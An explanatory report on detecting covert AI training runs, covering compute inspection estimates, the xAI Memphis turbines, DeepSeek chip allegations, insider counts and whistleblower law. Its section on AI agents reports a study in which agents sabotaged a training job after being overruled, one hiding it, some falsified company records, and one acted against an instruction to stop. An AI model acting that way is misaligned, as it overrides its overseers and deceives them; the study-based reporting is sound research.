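The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to estimate how much computing capacity could stay hidden under an inspection system. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, imagines that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, the group expects the two governments to locate about 98.5% of existing chips. They would find most of these in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and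 the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, puts about 99% of AI computing capacity in large data centres that governments could declare.

The group also estimated how much of the world's AI computing capacity China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Assuming that China begins preparing a year before the agreement and that both governments act competently, the group puts an 80% probability on the share being between 0.1% and 1.4%.

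Even these small shares would amount to a lot of computing power. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be about 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even 200,000 H100s could reach California's threshold in about two weeks. Alexander reports that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Kokotajlo likewise argues that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones. That might reassure a rival government that fears falling behind, but it would not reassure a regulator enforcing a fixed limit, because a company can break the limit even if its project lags behind the others.

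The estimates describe an effort by the Chinese state, and a company could hardly match it. A government can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace and withhold electricity records from foreign inspectors, but a company hiding from its own government can do neither. Some hiding places are also beyond a company's means. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that only a well-resourced state could train a frontier model under the sea, and that the site would be most visible during construction and maintenance.

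But a company today would face much weaker opposition than China does in the scenario. The estimates assume that inspectors can visit data centres, audit chip factories and demand sales records. Neither the EU's AI Office nor California has such a system. The AI Futures Project says that its members had differing intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. The 98.5% is a forecast of what two determined governments could achieve together, and Epoch AI's researchers have so far traced 78% to owners.

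### Gas turbines in Memphis

In June 2024, the Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. xAI did not hide the data centre, but it needed more power than local suppliers could provide, so it brought in gas turbines, and residents noticed them. In August, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents several local groups, asked the county health department for the turbines' air permits and learned there were none. SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* tells the story from the opponents' side.

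In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. On 9 April, photographs from a plane showed 35. The mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. The photographs couldn't show whether he was right, so SELC had thermal images taken about two weeks later. They showed heat from at least 33 turbines, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis*. SELC put the capacity of all 35 at 421 megawatts, about 40 times the level at which satellites reliably find data centres.

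The thermal images are good evidence, although they cannot show how many turbines were running when the mayor spoke. It was less clear whether the turbines were legal, because county officials maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit. In June, SELC gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. SELC says that xAI then removed the turbines that lacked permits. In July the county approved the other 15.

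The dispute resumed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for a second data centre. In January 2026 the EPA stated that such turbines need permits even if they are portable. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that nearly two weeks later, journalists flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site and found 15 turbines running without permits. Mississippi's regulator replied that state law treats turbines on trailers as mobile equipment and temporarily exempts them. xAI did not answer Floodlight's questions. In March the state gave the company a permit for 41 turbines.

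The NAACP sued xAI in April. On 30 October, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were "mobile sources", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The judge has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

Nobody accused xAI of illegal training, so the episode tests only the detection method. A non-profit with access to a plane could tell which generators were running at a site that hid nothing. It couldn't tell what the chips were computing, because they need power whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. The episode also shows that good evidence has little effect when authorities disagree about the law. The judge ruled 18 months after the first thermal images.

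### DeepSeek and the banned chips

American officials have alleged a violation by DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, but have published little of their evidence. In December 2025, the technology publication The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop a model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official made a similar claim about DeepSeek's next model.

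A US official alleged that DeepSeek had trained AI models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (2026). Arab News reported that the official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of their use. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. Both outlets treat the claim as an allegation.

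Outsiders therefore can't tell how the government found out. It might have used satellite images, intercepted messages, an informant or a supplier's records, and how easily a regulator could do the same depends on which it was. An official who supports tighter export controls may also have an interest in making the claim.

Even if DeepSeek used the chips, it may not be clear which rule it broke. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 American officials feared a gap in the export rules had let Chinese companies acquire Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries. Such a gap might excuse some purchases abroad, but would be a weaker defence for chips in Inner Mongolia.

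Suppliers can hold useful evidence about a customer's training. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, cited records of technical help that Nvidia had given DeepSeek with R1. The help concerned an older chip, the H800, so the records do not support the claim about Blackwell. But they show that a chip maker may know in some detail how a customer trains its models.

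More reports of Blackwell chips in China followed in November. Besides the fingerprints in Chinese models, Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at a large data centre in Shanghai. These reports and the American prosecutions for chip smuggling make the allegation against DeepSeek more plausible, but do not confirm that it had a cluster in Inner Mongolia.

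The government's suspicions had not led to a penalty by the summer. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of American agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Even if detection is good, a company that expects such restraint has less to fear from exposure.

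### Harder or easier to hide than past violations

The argument that frontier training is harder to hide rests mainly on its size. Volkswagen's software added nothing visible to its cars, and ZTE's routers looked like any other company's. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips from a few manufacturers, and the largest runs need buildings and power plants that residents and journalists can see and that show up in satellite images. A company starting from nothing would also risk exposure while it acquired the chips and built the facilities.

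The counterargument is that these traces rarely point to a crime. A rise in CFC-11 emissions was suspicious in itself, but lawful data centres everywhere use chips and electricity and give off heat, and a thermal image of a forbidden run would look like one of a permitted run. The heat also disappears much faster than the gas did, because a data centre cools soon after its chips stop. Investigators who arrived a year late would find ordinary hardware and, if the company had kept it there, a file containing the model. Training can also finish within months and needs no customers, so the company may have fewer outsiders to deceive than ZTE did.

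The stronger argument depends on the company. A newcomer would have to buy chips, find a building and arrange a power supply, and each step could attract attention. A leading developer already has all of these. If it owned 500,000 H100s, a run on 2% of them could reach California's threshold in about nine months, and the extra work would be far too small to show up in an estimate based on cooling equipment.

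Physical traces are therefore least useful against the companies best able to train a frontier model. To catch one of them, a regulator would need reliable records of how the chips had been used, or an employee willing to explain what was missing from the records.

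## Who inside an AI company would know and could report it

A leading developer could hide an illegal training run among its ordinary work, but would still need people to carry out the run. Any of them could tell a regulator if they knew the run was illegal and thought reporting it was worth the risk. AI agents can now do some of this work, so fewer people may need to know.

### The people behind a frontier model

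AI developers often publish the names of people who contributed to a model. Baker and colleagues counted the names for three prominent ones.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current teams may differ. Each company also decided whom to credit, which probably explains part of the eightfold gap between OpenAI and Google. The lists include people who only tested or released the model, but leave out most data-centre and supplier staff. Based on the number of core contributors to GPT-4 and Llama 3, roughly 100 to 200 people would probably know a large run well.

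Many others would see part of it:

| Group | What they would see | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | The decision, the budget and the company's reports to the authority | Technical details |
| Researchers and engineers | The number of chips, the length of the run and the size of the model | Whether the authority had approved it |
| Data-centre staff | Which chips were busy and how much power they used | What the chips were computing |
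| Finance, purchasing and legal staff | Invoices, contracts and some official reports | How the company used what it bought |
| Suppliers | Orders for chips, power and equipment | The same |

An engineer who knows the number of chips and the running time can estimate the training compute, so managers could hardly hide the size of the run from the people working on it. If managers falsely told them the authority had approved the run, perhaps 10 to 20 people would know it had not, including the executives who made the decision and the staff who prepared the false reports. This range is only a guess, because no company has published such a count.

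The number of people who would know also depends on where the company trains the model. A secret data centre needs builders, chip suppliers and maintenance staff, but a developer that used its own existing chips could leave most of these people out. Spreading the run over many small sites would make it harder to find by satellite, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that installing and operating hundreds or thousands of sites would take a much larger team than one data centre.

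To reach engineers whose managers have lied to them, Baker and colleagues suggest that the authority could let employees check, in confidence, what the company had declared about their own project. An engineer who had used 20,000 chips would then notice if the company had declared only 5,000. The company would have to send relevant staff to the authority's office regularly, for visits of equal length, so that it couldn't tell which of them had reported something.

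### When AI agents do the work

Software projects in 2026 show how much work one person can now direct. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, led most of that work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

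Both projects rewrote existing software, so the engineers had a working version to copy. Developers of a new frontier model have no finished version to copy, and people still have to install and repair the chips. The saving in staff may therefore be smaller for a training run, though still large. If 200 people knew that a run was illegal and each had a 0.2% chance per year of exposing it, the chance of exposure within two years would be about 55%, compared with about 8% if only 20 people knew.

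People who want to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems would remove this check if they did the work instead. A company planning an illegal training run would likewise depend less on engineers who might refuse to take part.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay whose author warns that it may not be rigorous, describes a hypothetical AI company where a few researchers direct thousands of AI workers. These workers cannot leave the building, and the company can record everything they do and erase their memories. It could also use AI to watch its remaining human staff for signs of whistleblowing. But the company would still need money and electricity, and a more alarming project would give employees a stronger reason to leak. The author considers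 a secret period of rapid AI self-improvement somewhat unlikely but plausible.

Baker and colleagues expect companies to keep some people, such as senior managers and data-centre staff, even if agents can do all the engineering. But the managers would have ordered the violation, and the data-centre staff might not know what the chips were computing. Agents would mainly replace the engineers, who would understand the training run without having ordered it.

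### Whether the agents would report it

A manager can give a human engineer an illegal order in private, but instructions to an AI agent usually leave a written record. Agents may also come across evidence in the company's files and messages. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers could probably train agents to investigate such evidence and report it when appropriate. But the company would control both the agents and the records, and ZTE removed records from its own databases.

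*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested how AI agents respond to conduct they might object to. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company has to run a training job that it believes will remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader has already overruled its objections. In another, a startup founder has moved $35,000 of company money to his own account and asks the agent to alter the records. The researchers ran each simulation 20 times per model and had another AI model classify the results. The table shows five of the models.

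| Model | Interfered with the training job | Tampered with the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The agents that interfered with the training job usually told the team, but Gemini hid its interference in 11 of its 19 cases. In one run of the fraud simulation, GPT-5.5 sent evidence to the lawyer closing down the company and warned investors, even though the founder had told it to stop.

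A company could not be sure that such agents would cooperate with an illegal run, but the study does not show that they would report one. The agents in the first simulation objected to the treatment of a model, not to a breach of the law. The researchers also looked for situations in which models misbehave, and 20 runs are too few to rank the models. In 12 of its 20 training-job runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, so it might act differently in real work. DeepSeek's model interfered with some training jobs but falsified the financial records every time, which suggests that an agent that objects to one kind of wrongdoing will not necessarily object to another.

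Developers also discourage their models from reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative. In their published rules, OpenAI tells its models to refuse illegal requests but not to act as whistleblowers, and Anthropic tells Claude to raise concerns or decline. They have good reason to do this, since a mistaken agent could expose an innocent person's private files. But if a model only refused, the company could retrain it or try another.

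Managers may find it easier to ask an AI agent than a person to break the rules. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to request profitable misconduct from AI agents than from humans, and the agents were more likely to comply. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to train AI agents that do engineering work to refuse and report violations. A company could secretly undo this training, but the people who undid it could report the company.

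### What the law protects

An illegal training run might harm nobody for years, so a whistleblower would need protection before any damage occurred. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already gives this protection to workers who report a violation of any local, state or federal law, either to a government agency or within their company.

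Suppose a law banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and an engineer in San Francisco reported one to the authorities in its first week. California's Labor Code would protect the engineer because the run was illegal, even if it had harmed no one. It would not protect the engineer if the company had only broken a promise under the White House accord, because the accord is not law.

SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects reports of catastrophic danger, even if no harm has happened yet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes such danger as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the act, for instance by making false statements about catastrophic risk. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk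 of critical safety incidents. An engineer who kept the chips running would probably have to rely on the Labor Code.

| Law | Status | Reports it covers | Main gap for covert training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Violations of any law | Dangers that break no law |
| SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53 | Most engineers |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | In force | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Models that a company never puts on the market |
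| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Substantial and specific dangers, as well as violations of law | Not yet law |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate | Violations of chip export rules | The training itself |

In late 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns under the AI Act, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* A worker could use it to tell the AI Office that a company had failed to declare a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A report about a model used only in-house might not count as reporting a breach, because the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the market.

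American workers outside California have less certain protection. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) found no federal law that specifically protects AI workers. In 44 states, employees have some protection against dismissal for disclosures in the public interest, but courts have required them to identify a specific violation of a statute. A legal limit on training would help them meet that requirement. The weaker protection matters for data-centre staff, who often work outside California for a company other than the AI developer.

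Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers across the country. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues report that the amendment would also cover contractors.

A whistleblower would also need evidence, and training logs may be trade secrets. LawAI notes that a 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. The law does not protect someone who gives them to a journalist, though journalists first exposed ZTE and Huawei.

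Legal protection can also take years to help. Wilson and colleagues describe how an official investigation prompted by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years.

Existing whistleblower awards may not suit covert training either. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) says that the Justice Department's pilot programme excludes people involved in the crime, which could rule out many of the people who knew about a secret training run. Awards based on fines would also be too small under a law like SB 53, where 30% of the maximum penalty is $300,000. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer payments and anonymous reporting for export violations, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training.

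### What AI staff have done so far

In 2024 OpenAI was requiring departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or else lose shares they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After the terms became public, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove them from future contracts.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover dangers that were still legal. In July, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company required its consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and published its whistleblowing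 policy in October. Transformer points out that the policy sends reports to the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

Disputes over retaliation have continued. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. At the start of October, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reported three more dismissals. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), the researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

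Outsiders cannot easily tell which side is right, but the dismissals may discourage other employees from reporting either way. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

Some concerns stayed inside the company for much longer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had been raising security concerns internally since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The article appeared almost four years after the launch, once OpenAI had disclosed finding a recording device in an executive conference room.

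The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who want to report concerns, has identified more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies. It has published 22 of them, six with named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous. The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six of them concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. Most of the named whistleblowers complained internally first.

Six cases at OpenAI in a year suggest that its staff talk more readily than Volkswagen's engineers, who are not known to have told a regulator about their software until 2015. But these cases come from the whole company, not from a small group sharing one secret. The AIWI collection mainly describes weak safety work, harm to children, government contracts and misleading claims, and its published findings mention no illegal training run. AIWI relied on public information and did not ask the companies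 to confirm the accounts.

### Fear of the technology and loyalty to the company

AI workers who fear the technology may have a stronger moral reason to report a violation than Volkswagen's engineers had. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 cases chosen at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. But the lists include only people who spoke up and became well known, so they cannot show how many others had the same beliefs and kept quiet.

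Even willing whistleblowers might act too late. At least 67% of those in the sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a training run can finish in six months. Half reported first to someone inside their organisation. If managers were hiding the run, an internal report would warn them.

Money and loyalty discourage reporting. An employee with $2 million in shares may lose far more by reporting a violation than any current whistleblower award is likely to repay. Others may think that breaking the limit is justified because a more reckless rival would otherwise get ahead. Some may not know what they are allowed to do. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement.

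A whistleblower also has to convince someone. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the public might dismiss a warning about a powerful secret model as hype. A report of an illegal training run would be easier to check if it gave the data centre, the dates and the number of chips, because a regulator with access to the site could compare those details with the site's records.

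The company would also choose who worked on the run. Employees who have openly warned about AI are easy to identify, so managers could keep them off the project and pick people who needed the money or believed in the work. But managers could not choose everyone who might notice the run. Only 20% to 33% of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker had taken part in the wrongdoing, and the engineer who exposed the *Caribbean Princess* had not. The person most likely to report a covert run may be a colleague on another team who wonders why so many chips are unavailable.
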